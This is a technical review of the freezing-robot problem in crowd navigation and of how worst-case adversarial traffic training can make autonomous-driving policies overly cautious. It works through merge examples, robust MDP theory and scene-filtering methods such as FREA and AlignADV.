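In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the method in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Their robot had to travel six metres through a crowd of five to thirty customers. The customers followed no script, although signs on the doors warned them about a robot. They had trouble noticing the first version, so the researchers enlarged it to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, but the planner received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. The team collected 488 runs over about three months.

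The experiment compared two cooperative planners with a non-cooperative one that predicted each person's movement separately. One cooperative planner assumed a single known destination for each person, and the other allowed for several possible ones. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

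The non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of its runs, more than three times as often as the better cooperative planner. But it also faced denser crowds, with only 52 of its 126 runs in the three sparsest density bands, compared with 74 of 108 for the better cooperative planner. The last column of the table corrects for this by applying each planner's failure rate at each density to the crowds that the non-cooperative planner faced.

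| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, at equal crowd densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, one destination per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, several possible destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

With the correction, the better cooperative planner was unsafe about half as often as the non-cooperative one. That is still a large difference, but the highest-density bands contain only a few runs. The operator also walked within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people moved around it.

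When the non-cooperative planner failed, it usually kept the robot moving rather than stopping it. It found no safe path through the crowd, so the robot crept along the walls, where it couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid collisions. The overly cautious forecast therefore made the robot less safe. Trautman and colleagues regard this creeping along the walls as a form of the freezing problem.

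A fourth planner did literally freeze. It drove straight towards the goal at up to 0.3 metres per second and slowed or stopped whenever it predicted a collision within half a second. It was always safe by design, but if a run began with more than 0.55 people per square metre, it barely moved or waited for the crowd to thin. Human operators steering the robot remotely also had no unsafe runs, and they kept moving in denser crowds. The better cooperative planner performed about as well as the operators at densities approaching one person per square metre according to the conference paper, or 0.8 according to the journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015).

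### Robots that learn to get through

Many later systems learned to move through simulated crowds by reinforcement learning, without computing an explicit joint forecast. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, counted a robot as frozen if its forward speed stayed below 0.2 metres per second for ten seconds. In a simulated corridor, supermarket and airport, a conventional planner froze in 65%, 82% and 84% of runs, and a learned one in 17%, 10% and 5%. However, the learned planner reached its goal in 20%, 4% and 24% of runs, because it usually lost track of its own position. Lost robots didn't count as frozen, so the freezing rates alone greatly overstate its success. After the researchers added a learned routine for recovering its position, it reached its goal in 61–68% of runs, but it froze in 28% of airport runs, up from 5%.

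*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) tries to avoid freezing without relying on anyone's cooperation. The robot predicts where nearby walkers will be, marks out the zone where they could block it, and turns just enough to miss that zone. In one simulated test, a pedestrian walked straight at the robot from three metres away and stopped in front of it. Frozone never froze, while three other planners froze every time. Even so, the paper acknowledges that robots can't avoid freezing altogether without human cooperation. An overlapping team later called Frozone too conservative for crowds of more than one person per square metre. The team's new system, *CoMet* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2021), sends the robot between people who don't seem to be together and relies on them to make room. It reduced freezing by up to 57%.

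A robot can also signal people to make room. Nishimura and Yonetani (2020), in *L2B*, trained one in simulation to choose between going round people and beeping at them, with penalties for relying too much on either. Compared with an earlier learned policy that couldn't beep, it cut timeouts from 11.6% to zero and collisions from 18.4% to 9.4% in a crowd of 20. In a crowd of 15, timeouts fell from 15.8% to 0.2%, but collisions rose from 6.4% to 11.8%, so the robot kept moving but was less safe. People who are standing and talking may not notice a robot, so Cruz-Maya (2020), in *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot*, trained a humanoid robot to touch the hand of the person in its way.

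The problem remains unsolved in 2026. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still calls it a key issue and reduces it by having the robot follow groups of pedestrians going its way. *TASC* (2026) repeats the original diagnosis that a planner freezes if it doesn't model how people make room for the robot.

A robot that assumes others will cooperate can still freeze. A standard method called ORCA assumes that each of two approaching parties will make half the adjustment needed to avoid a collision. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, found that ORCA stays safe in dense simulated crowds but often freezes, because there may be no speed and direction that satisfy all its constraints. Their own learned policy reached its goal in over 99% of runs in crowds of up to 2.33 people per square metre, but only 86% of runs were free of collisions. They also point out that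 large collision penalties can encourage freezing, so a learned policy could become overcautious even in a cooperative crowd.

Some current benchmarks deliberately leave out cooperation with the robot. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses a simulator in which 20 people avoid one another but ignore the robot, which stops it from learning to barge through. They share 144 square metres, about 0.14 people per square metre, so the robot usually has space to go round them. A much denser crowd that ignored the robot would recreate the conditions of Trautman's argument.

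### From crowds to traffic

The non-cooperative planner assumes that people ignore the robot. Adversarial traffic responds to the ego vehicle, and can speed up to close a gap where a real driver might ease off to let the car in. This could cause freezing in much lighter traffic. A planner that expects to be ignored runs out of space only in a dense crowd, but a single adversarial car can close the only usable gap. The head-on test in *Frozone* is a rough parallel, because one pedestrian who walked up and blocked the way froze three planners.

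How uncooperative other drivers are in worst-case training depends on the permitted behaviours and on the adversary temperature. If only one vehicle is hostile, as in ADV-0, and the others replay recordings, one driver works against the policy, the rest do not react to it, and none makes room for it.

The comparison fits merging into dense traffic best. There may be no adequate gap until a driver in the target lane slows down, and that driver may not slow down until the merging car signals and edges over. A perfect forecast of each driver separately would show an unbroken line of cars, just as it shows the two pedestrians staying shoulder to shoulder. A car that always hangs back also produces no evidence of which drivers would have let it in. Even attempted merges can go badly in adversarial training, so the training data may include few merges that succeed because another driver made room.

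The freezing robot problem applies less well to an unprotected turn, where a car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. In heavy traffic, the turning car may need someone to let it through. But oncoming drivers have priority, so waiting is often correct, and the wait can end without anyone yielding, when a gap opens or the lights change.

Most driving needs far less negotiation than crossing a cafeteria. Lanes keep vehicles apart, and right-of-way rules settle in advance who goes first. Lanes also limit the uncertainty explosion, because a car's future position is uncertain mainly along its lane, while a pedestrian can turn in any direction. A car can follow another through dense traffic without anyone having to make room for it. The freezing Trautman describes should therefore occur mainly where paths cross or merge, and a test that consists mostly of lane-following could miss it.

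Speed makes the cooperative remedy harder to use. The cafeteria robot can approach someone to see whether they move, and it can stop within half a second, travelling less than 15 centimetres. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop. In a slow queue, a car can edge forward and watch the other driver's response, much as the robot does. On a fast motorway, it has to judge the other driver's intentions much earlier, and a wrong guess is far more dangerous. Stopping is also less safe for a car than for the robot, because fast vehicles may be approaching from behind.

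The biggest difference is how the two systems make decisions. The cafeteria planner compares possible paths at each step, so a better forecast can get it moving at the next one. A trained driving policy usually makes no such comparison. Its caution is built into its parameters, so changing it generally requires more training. But the policy can learn to use other drivers' cooperation without an explicit model of it, if some of its training traffic cooperates. It might also learn to tell hostile drivers from ordinary ones if they behave differently early enough.

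Trautman's argument therefore doesn't prove that worst-case training produces a policy that freezes. A planner gets stuck because it finds no acceptable path forward at that moment, whereas a policy learns to wait if waiting earned a higher return during training than going did. Which earned more depends on the rewards as well as the traffic.

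## Why can waiting be the best answer to a worst-case opponent?

Waiting can be the correct solution to the problem the designer set, rather than a result of poor training. If the objective counts only the worst traffic, and merging in that traffic ends in a crash, the policy with the highest score is one that doesn't merge. In that case, more training won't make the policy less cautious, because it brings the policy closer to that solution.

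### One merge

Suppose a car has 50 metres left to drive and must first merge into a lane of moving traffic. The next driver in that lane is hostile with probability p, and a hostile driver always hits the car if it merges. The car's reward is the ADV-0 reward described earlier, except that the crash penalty can vary. The car gets one point per metre, 0.1 times its speed at each step, and 10 points for arriving. At ten steps a second, a car moving at v metres per second covers v/10 metres per step and gets a speed bonus of v/10, so the bonus adds one more point per metre at any speed.

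A clean merge earns 2 × 50 + 10 = 110 points. A crash after 10 metres earns 20 − C, where C is the crash penalty. A car that waits until the scene ends earns nothing. Leaving discounting aside for now, the expected return from merging is

$$(1-p)\cdot 110+p\,(20-C)=110-p\,(90+C)$$

so merging beats waiting when p is below 110/(90 + C).

| Crash penalty C | Merging pays if p is below | Best choice if p = 1 | Best choice if p = 0.01 |
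|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | any value | Merge (+10) | Merge (+109) |
| 100 | 0.58 | Wait (merging earns −80) | Merge (+108) |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | Wait (merging earns −980) | Merge (+99) |

A pure worst-case objective sets p to 1, so the best policy waits whenever C is above 20. The scenario is solvable, since waiting avoids the crash, but the only safe action makes no progress.

ADV-0 itself uses a crash penalty of 10, which makes the best policy in this example reckless. A car that crashes after 10 metres still scores 10 points more than one that never moved, so the car should merge even if a crash is certain. If the crash came at the very start of the merge, waiting would be better, but only when p was above 0.92. Minimax training with this reward therefore need not make a policy timid. The risk of timidity arises when a designer notices how small the crash penalty is and raises it.

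Raising the crash penalty C is reasonable in itself, because a real crash is far worse than losing a few metres of progress. In ordinary traffic, if one driver in 100 is hostile, merging is better than waiting until C reaches about 10,900, and if one in 100,000 is hostile, until C reaches about 11 million. Against the pure worst case, the limit stays at 20 however rare hostile drivers are.

The waiting policy is not too cautious under the strict version of the earlier definition, because a car that never merges never crashes here, while one that always merges crashes in 1% of attempts. The looser version requires a crash penalty, which the designer has already set at C = 100. With that penalty, the waiting policy gives up about 108 points at every opportunity in traffic with 1% hostile drivers, so it is too cautious by the designer's valuation. Someone who values crashes differently could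 disagree.

### Softening the worst case

ADV-0 doesn't aim for the pure worst case. Its ideal adversary starts from realistic traffic and makes each possible future Y more likely the lower the policy's return in it:

$$P_{\text{adv}}(Y)\;\propto\;P_{\text{real}}(Y)\,\exp\!\big(-J(\pi,Y)/\tau\big)$$

J(π, Y) is the return of policy π when the traffic follows Y, and P_real is the distribution of realistic traffic, which in practice comes from a network trained on recordings. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* derives this formula as the best strategy for an adversary whose objective is to lower the return, with a penalty for departing from realistic traffic. The temperature τ sets the strength of that penalty.

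Take the same merge with C = 100 and 1% hostile drivers in realistic traffic. Let q be the probability that the policy merges. The adversary knows q, but it picks the driver before it sees whether the car will merge this time. Against a hostile driver the policy earns −80q on average, and against an ordinary one 110q. The formula then gives the odds that the policy faces a hostile driver in training:

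$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\,e^{190q/\tau}$$

If the policy always merges and τ is 20, more than 99% of the drivers it meets are hostile, so it would do better to wait. But if it never merges, its return is zero against everyone and the adversary has nothing to gain from hostility. The hostile share then falls back to 1%, and the policy would do better to merge. The two sides are in equilibrium only when merging and waiting earn the same, which requires p = 110/190, or odds of 11 to 8. Solving for q gives

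$$e^{190q/\tau}=99\cdot\frac{11}{8}\approx 136,\qquad q\approx\frac{\tau\ln 136}{190}\approx 0.026\,\tau$$

| Adversary temperature τ | Chance of merging at equilibrium | Average return per opportunity in realistic traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 108 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 56 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.3 |

As τ approaches zero, so does the chance of merging. Above a τ of about 39, the adversary is too mild to deter any merges. Between these values, the policy declines some merges that it should accept in realistic traffic at the stated crash penalty. A merge probability of 0.13 means accepting about one gap in eight over many similar merges.

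The effect of the temperature depends on the size of the returns. If a designer multiplied every reward and penalty by ten and left τ alone, the adversary would behave as if τ had been divided by ten. Whether ADV-0's τ of 0.1 is harsh or mild therefore depends on the reward used with it. In this example, that τ would nearly eliminate merging with C = 100, but with the published C = 10 the policy merges at any temperature.

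Training may not settle at the equilibrium. When the policy and the adversary take turns training, a policy that frequently merges makes the adversary more hostile, which pushes the policy towards waiting. Once the policy waits more, the adversary gains less from hostility. The policy could swing between merging and waiting, so its behaviour might depend on when the researchers stopped training.

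ADV-0's worst case is also limited in practice, because the adversary can choose only among the 32 paths that its generator proposes. If those were independent draws and 1% of realistic paths were hostile, only about 27% of scenes would contain a hostile path. Even if the adversary always chose the most damaging path, p would be 0.27, and at C = 100 the policy should still merge. But the generator also learns, and raising the hostile share of its proposals from 1% to just 2.7% would bring p to 0.58, where merging is no longer better than waiting. A small change in the generator's proposals can therefore decide whether the policy merges, even though each path still looks plausible on its own.

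*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* offers a theorem that might seem to rule out harm in real traffic. It says that the policy's real return is at least its return against the adversary, minus a penalty that grows with the distance between adversarial and realistic traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}}\;\ge\;J_{\text{adv}}-\frac{\gamma\,V_{\max}\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

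V_max is the largest value the return can take, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For the merge, with V_max = 110, γ = 0.99 and the equilibrium above, D_KL is about 2 and the penalty is about 21,700 points. The theorem guarantees that the policy will earn at least −21,700 in an episode, but the worst possible result is only about −100. Even a tight bound of this form wouldn't rule out a timid policy, because it limits how badly the policy can do without limiting how much better another policy could do.

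### Adversaries that want a crash

In the merge above, an adversary that seeks crashes and one that seeks low returns produce the same hostile driver. The two differ when a policy stops for drivers who only look dangerous. A crash-seeking adversary gains nothing from such a stop, so the policy can protect itself by standing still. An adversary that lowers the whole return gains whenever the policy stalls, so it will look for traffic that causes stalling.

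Suppose that in realistic traffic 90% of drivers leave a gap, 9% speed up briefly and then let the car in, and 1% speed up and hit it. The policy can't tell the last two groups apart in time, so it merges only in front of drivers who leave a gap and waits for the rest. Because it never crashes, a softened crash-seeking adversary leaves the realistic mix unchanged, and only 10% of training scenes have a driver who speeds up. A return-lowering adversary at τ = 20 raises that share to 96%, because the policy earns nothing in those scenes. Nine in ten of the drivers who speed up still let the car in. At C = 100, going in front of them is therefore worth 110 − 0.1 × 190 = 91 points on average, and the policy has many chances to learn this.

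This pressure against stalling has limits. Once the policy starts to go, hostile drivers do more damage than bluffers, so the adversary shifts towards them. A return-lowering adversary could also block the road completely, and the policy would then lose points for stalling but have no way to avoid it. Training against this kind of adversary therefore penalizes needless waiting more heavily but doesn't ensure that the policy stops waiting.

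ADV-0's stated aim is to lower the whole return, and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* shows scenes in which the adversary makes the ego vehicle stall at an intersection or leave its lane without a crash. But its shortcut for scoring paths follows this aim less closely. The shortcut relies on old drives that can't react to a proposed path, so the path can lower the estimated return only by overlapping with the ego vehicle, and earlier overlaps lower it more. The estimate therefore doesn't directly reflect whether a path would make the car hesitate.

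Even so, the chosen paths caused more failures of other kinds. ADV-0 tested the selection against a policy that could react, simulating all 32 proposals in each of 20 held-out scenes, at four stages of training and with five random seeds. Choosing paths by estimated return led to a crash in 51% of cases and a failure without a collision in 21%. Choosing them by collision alone led to a crash in 57% and a failure without a collision in 8%. Perhaps a path that cuts across the route early forces a reacting car to stop or swerve where the estimate assumed a crash. Traffic chosen to lower the policy's return still mostly causes crashes, at least with this reward.

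*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, objects to modelling the attacker and the driver as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. It argues that a realistic attacker mainly wants a crash, while the driver also cares about speed and comfort. It describes the policies from earlier zero-sum training as conservative but robust. The paper's adversary is rewarded only for safety failures and can act at only a few moments per episode. This adversary distorts what the car observes and doesn't change the traffic itself, so the results don't transfer directly to hostile traffic, but the structure of the game is relevant.

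By the reasoning above, their crash-seeking adversary should leave standing still as a safe option, but their reward makes it unattractive. At each step, the driver's reward is its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 if it crashes. The crash penalty therefore equals the reward for one step at top speed, though the driver also loses any later rewards if the episode ends. A car that stands still earns nothing. So whether waiting is the best choice depends on the driver's reward as well as the adversary's goal. With a small crash penalty and a steady reward for speed, a policy could keep moving against an adversary that only seeks crashes. With a very large penalty, it could freeze even against an adversary that tries to lower the driver's whole return.

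### What a delay costs

So far the car has had to merge now or never. Usually it can wait a few seconds and try again, so the best choice also depends on how much the delay reduces its reward. Under the ADV-0 reward, only the discount factor and the end of the episode penalise delay. The speed bonus does not, because it comes to one point per metre at any speed. Without discounting, a car earns 110 points whether it covers the 50 metres in 5 seconds or 50.

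ADV-0 discounts by 0.99 per step, so at ten steps a second a reward loses half its value if it arrives 6.9 seconds later. A crash comes early and most of the reward comes late, so discounting favours waiting in this respect. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second with C = 100, discounting makes the clean merge worth about 85 points and the crash about −72, which lowers the highest acceptable p from 0.58 to 0.54. But discounting also reduces the value of merging later. If a safe gap is sure to open in three seconds, postponing the merge reduces its value by 26%, and waiting is better only when p is above 0.14. Without discounting, and with enough time left, waiting would be better at any risk above zero.

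Good drivers wait like this constantly. The nine-second scene further limits how long the car can wait. Driving 50 metres at 10 metres per second takes five seconds, which leaves four for waiting. Each second of waiting beyond that loses 20 points of progress, and the car also misses the arrival bonus. In a longer episode, the same policy could wait much longer and still arrive. The effect of the discount factor also depends on the length of a step. With one decision per second, a factor of 0.99 would give a half-life of 69 seconds, and the car would tolerate much longer waits.

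Designers can penalise waiting directly. If a car that never merges loses W points, waiting is the better choice in the pure worst case only when C is above 20 + W. Without such a penalty, a car that keeps waiting for a better gap will freeze if the traffic in each new gap is as bad as in the last. That would be a long run of bad luck in real traffic, but it is a built-in assumption of some worst-case models.

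### A fresh worst case at every step

Those models come from robust control, which originally addressed a different problem: errors in estimated probabilities. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning problems, includes the probability of each possible next situation after each action. In practice, people estimate these probabilities from limited data. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, observe that the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in these estimates. The robust approach replaces each estimate with a set of candidates and looks for the policy that does best under the worst candidates. The imaginary opponent that picks the worst candidates is conventionally called nature.

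For this to be computable in the usual way, step by step from the end backwards, Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, needs an assumption called rectangularity. Nature's choice in one situation must not restrict its choices in any other. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the result as an adversary that can minimise the value of each state independently. The value V of a situation s is then

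$$V(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of candidate probabilities after action a in situation s, and s′ is the next situation. The minimum sits inside every step, so nature picks a new worst case each time.

Iyengar uses an urn to show what can go wrong. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a player learns first whether it is green and later its exact colour. The chance of red is 1/3, whatever the proportion. But under rectangularity, nature may use a different urn at each stage. At the first stage it can make all 60 unknown balls green, so the chance that the ball isn't green is 1/3. At the second it can make all 60 blue, so the chance that a ball known not to be green is red is also 1/3. The worst-case chance of red is then 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9,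 which no single urn could produce.

The equivalent on the road is a driver whose character changes from moment to moment. Suppose the designer knows that at most one of the next five drivers is hostile, and that a hostile driver closes the gap as soon as the car edges forward. A policy that tries the gaps in turn and backs off when one closes gets into the lane by the second attempt, even in the worst case. But "at most one in five" makes what can happen at one gap depend on what happens at the others, and rectangularity rules out that dependence. The rectangular version therefore has to allow every gap to close. In its worst case the car never gets in, so if edging forward carries any penalty, the best policy is not to try.

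*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) makes the general point that treating each situation separately can be very conservative when common factors affect them all. Traffic has many such factors. A driver who is in a hurry now will probably still be in a hurry in two seconds, and rain lengthens everyone's stopping distance at once.

Iyengar also compares an opponent that can change its choice every time the same situation recurs with one that must repeat its earlier choice, and proves that both do exactly the same damage to a policy that always responds to the same situation in the same way. The freedom to change therefore matters only if the policy could have remembered what happened before and adapted to it. A driving policy that remembers how the neighbouring car behaved a moment ago could benefit from a consistent opponent, and a rectangular model would not capture that benefit. The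 result doesn't cover links between different situations, such as those between the five gaps.

Models also differ in whether nature sees the current action before it chooses. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) notes that solutions are generally less conservative when nature has to commit first. The softened merge does not always follow this pattern. Its adversary committed before seeing whether the car would merge, so the policy could protect itself by merging only some of the time. If the adversary could react to the decision, waiting on some occasions would no longer make it milder on others. The policy should then always merge when τ is above about 17 and never merge below that. At τ = 5, the car would never merge, instead of merging 13% of the time. At τ = 20, the reacting adversary produces the bolder policy, because the car would merge every time instead of about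 half the time.

In practice ADV-0 is closer to the consistent opponent, because it samples one path for one vehicle at the start of a scene and keeps to it. Its proof that training converges applies to a harsher, idealised game in which the adversary re-optimises at every step and after every action. The proof is therefore little guide to how timid the trained policy will be, and training in the idealised game could produce a different policy.

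### Paying for robustness with average performance

Worst-case planning treats the most likely traffic as just one more candidate. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, object that this can produce a policy whose performance is mediocre under every candidate. They propose to score each policy π both ways and maximise a weighted sum:

$$\lambda\,J_{\text{expected}}(\pi)+(1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{worst}}(\pi)$$

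J_expected is the return under the designer's best estimate of the world, J_worst is the return under the worst candidate, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Xu and Mannor compute the best policies for all values of λ at once, so a decision maker can compare all the compromises before choosing.

Their example is a machine that costs more to run as it wears out, with uncertain running costs. The policy that is best on the estimated costs has a total estimated cost of 16.8 and a worst-case cost of 29.3. The policy that is best in the worst case lowers the worst-case cost to 25.7 but raises the estimated cost to 18.8. Both changes are about 12%, so neither policy is clearly a bad choice. The trade-off in the merge is much less balanced. With C = 100 and 1% hostile drivers, the worst-case policy avoids a loss of 80 in the worst case but gives up 108 on average. Merging has the better weighted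 score when λ is above 0.43, or above 0.91 if C = 1,000.

The efficient method works when only the rewards are uncertain, as with the machine. Hostile traffic changes what happens next, and Xu and Mannor give an example where the best compromise then depends on how the system reached its present situation, so finding it may be intractable. A training algorithm can still approximate it, for example by mixing ordinary and hostile scenes, but can't guarantee that the resulting policy is the best for a given weight.

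*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) later proposed limiting the adversary, so that nature picks the worst probability distribution consistent with what the designer already knows. ADV-0's softened adversary follows a similar idea, but it is penalized for departing from realistic traffic instead of facing a fixed limit. If road data showed that at most 5% of drivers in such a merge are hostile, nature could set p no higher than 0.05. Merging would then be worth at least 100 points with C = 100 and 55 with C = 1,000, so the car should merge. The 5% limit is hard to establish because the recordings contain few dangerous encounters from which to estimate it.

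## How do unavoidable crashes in training teach a policy to give up?

In the merging example, the policy learned correctly, since waiting earned the most reward against its training traffic. Unavoidable crashes could also make a policy timid by disrupting the learning itself. When the car crashes whatever it does, all actions earn nearly the same reward, so small differences that would normally be irrelevant determine how the policy changes.

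### When every action ends in a crash

Many algorithms compare actions by their advantage:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Q(s, a) is the expected return after action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take there. The algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, with 50 metres to go, when a hostile car comes at it from the right. If the ego vehicle continues, the hostile car hits it after one second. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops within 8.3 metres and the hostile car hits it after two seconds. In the solvable version, the lane to the left is free and the ego vehicle can get past by swerving into it. In the unsolvable version, parked lorries block that lane, so swerving also ends in a crash after one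 second. The reward is the same as in the merging example, with a crash penalty of 100 and a discount factor of 0.99 per step. The advantages are calculated for a policy that tries all three actions equally often.

| Action | Return, solvable | Advantage, solvable | Return, unsolvable | Advantage, unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | −72 | −54 | −72 | −2 |
| Swerve left | +85 | +103 | −72 | −2 |
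| Brake | −67 | −49 | −67 | +4 |

When the lane is free, the policy gets a strong signal to swerve. When it is blocked, the largest advantage is nearly 30 times smaller and favours braking, which only postpones the crash. Discounting creates this preference, because a penalty one second later counts about 10% less. If the penalty also grew with impact speed, braking would have an even larger advantage.

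Braking gives up about three points of progress, so postponing an unavoidable crash is only worthwhile if the crash penalty is above about 38. ADV-0's penalty is 10, so an unavoidable crash would, if anything, teach the policy to keep driving rather than brake.

Braking before an unavoidable crash is also good driving. It leads to timidity only if the habit spreads to solvable scenes. That could happen because one network handles every scene, so an update that makes braking more likely in a hopeless scene may do the same in scenes that look similar. But updates from solvable scenes discourage braking much more strongly. In this example, it would take 13 or 14 hopeless scenes to cancel the effect of one solvable scene.

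Mei and colleagues argue that when every action gets the same penalty, the policy loses its useful learning signal and collapses into over-conservative driving. But losing that signal doesn't by itself make a policy more or less cautious. Something else has to tilt it towards caution, such as the discounting in this example. Scenes with unavoidable crashes more certainly waste training time and add noise to the updates, which slows learning without necessarily making the policy timid.

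If the car could have avoided the crash by hanging back a few seconds earlier, the scenario was solvable at the start. Training then gives the policy a clear signal to hang back, and the explanation from the merging example applies.

### Earlier attempts to leave a way out

Researchers were trying to exclude unsolvable scenes several years before AlignADV, Mei and colleagues' training system. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) presented STRIVE, which alters the other vehicles' movements in a recorded scene until one of them collides with the ego vehicle, the one driven by the planner under test. Some of the resulting scenes are useless, for example when several cars squeeze the ego vehicle from all sides. STRIVE therefore keeps the other vehicles on their hostile paths and runs a second search for a plausible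 path that lets the ego vehicle avoid the crash. If it finds none, it discards the scene. Earlier work had required the hostile vehicle to miss the ego vehicle's recorded path, which guarantees a way out but excludes any attack on that path.

A failed search doesn't prove that no escape exists, so STRIVE may discard some solvable scenes. It was also slow, taking six to seven minutes to generate a scene with ten vehicles. Rempe and colleagues used the scenes to tune the settings of a rule-based planner, but at that speed it would take a long time to train a reinforcement learning policy that needs thousands of fresh scenes.

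Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, built the restriction into the adversary's own training. They define

$$V_h^{*}(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}h(s_t)$$

where h is −1 while the ego vehicle keeps a minimum distance from every other vehicle, and positive when it doesn't. If V*_h(s) is zero or less, at least one policy can keep the car safe from situation s onwards. All such situations together form the largest feasible region. FREA estimates this region from drives by several different driving systems, because a single system would reveal only the situations that it can handle itself. While the ego vehicle stays inside the region, the adversary learns to be as hostile as it can. Once the vehicle leaves the region or is about to, the adversary learns to bring it back.

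At intersections in one simulated town, the test car crashed in 37.5% of runs against an unrestricted adversary and in 5.0% against FREA's. In a second town, the rates were 30.0% and 5.7%. Chen and colleagues used these adversaries to test driving systems, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy trained against them would drive. They also report that the estimated region changes with the training settings, mainly because they had too little data.

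In FREA, "feasible" only means that the ego vehicle can keep its distance. In one of the paper's examples, a faster car cuts off the ego vehicle as it turns right, and the ego vehicle has to stop and wait. A scene in which the ego vehicle could only ever wait, as in the merging example, would still count as feasible.

Newer generators use the same idea. *SaFeR* (2026) learns a feasible region and confines hostile behaviour to it, while *ScenePilot* (2026) searches for physically survivable scenes that are too hard for the current policy.

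### Traffic that has to solve its own challenge

Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, required the traffic to demonstrate a solution. One policy, the teacher, controls some of the vehicles and tries to make those controlled by another policy, the student, collide. The teacher must then drive all the vehicles through the same scene without a collision. Its reward is, in simplified form,

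$$R_{\text{teacher}}=C_{\text{student}}-C_{\text{teacher}}+\beta\,I$$

C_student is the expected number of student vehicles that collide, and C_teacher is the expected number of collisions when the teacher drives every vehicle. I, which has weight β, measures how closely the traffic resembles recorded driving. A crash that the teacher also can't avoid earns no reward.

Zhang and colleagues found that removing the solvability term, C_teacher, cut the student's collision rate in hand-designed motorway emergencies from 8.8% to 2.1%, but raised it from zero to 1.75% in ordinary recorded motorway traffic. They describe the student trained without the term as overly cautious, making needless, extreme evasive manoeuvres.

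This is direct evidence that unsolvable scenes can damage ordinary driving, but the reported damage is swerving too readily, not stopping. The comparison doesn't measure progress either. The student trained without the term ended up an average of 6.75 metres from where the human driver did, compared with 5.79 metres with it, but it could have been ahead, behind or to one side.

The same experiments also show that a policy can become slow even when its training scenes are solvable. Zhang and colleagues used the trained teacher to create training data for two complete driving systems, which learned from an expert planner's demonstrations. One system made almost normal progress in ordinary motorway traffic. The other, which maps which space around it is occupied without identifying separate objects, covered 35% less distance than when it learned from ordinary traffic. This system had no collisions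 in the ordinary scenes after either kind of training, so the slower version was too cautious by the earlier definition, unless the test was too small to catch rare crashes.

The slower version had no collisions in the emergencies, while the version trained on ordinary traffic collided in 52% of them. Training the same system directly on those emergencies slowed it about as much, which suggests that the slowdown comes from how this system responds to hard scenes in general. The system also learned by imitation, so its results can't show what a policy would do when it learns from rewards against an adversary.

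### How AlignADV filters its traffic

AlignADV, from June 2026, adds a solvability condition to reinforcement learning against hostile traffic. Its generator should lower the current policy's return as far as possible, but only in scenes that some policy could handle:

$$\min_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi_\theta,\phi')\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\phi')\ge\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

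Here φ′ is the scene after the generator has made one vehicle hostile, and δ_safe is the lowest acceptable return.

Nobody can try every possible policy, so a rule-based expert stands in for the best one. The generator proposes 32 paths for the hostile vehicle, and the simulator runs the expert against each. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. The expert has perfect information, including where every other vehicle will be next. It brakes if it foresees a collision from the front or side, and accelerates if another vehicle is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear.

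The expert steers only to follow its lane. In the earlier example with a free left lane, the expert would brake and the hostile car would hit it. AlignADV would then label the scene unsolvable, even though a swerve would avoid the crash. The filter can therefore exclude scenes that would have taught the policy to avoid crashes by steering.

After labelling, AlignADV pairs a solvable path with an unsolvable one from the same scene. It adjusts the generator with direct preference optimisation, a method originally developed for language models, to make the solvable path more likely relative to the unsolvable one. It skips scenes where all 32 paths are solvable. If none are solvable, it prefers one path over another when the expert gets at least 2% further along the route before failing.

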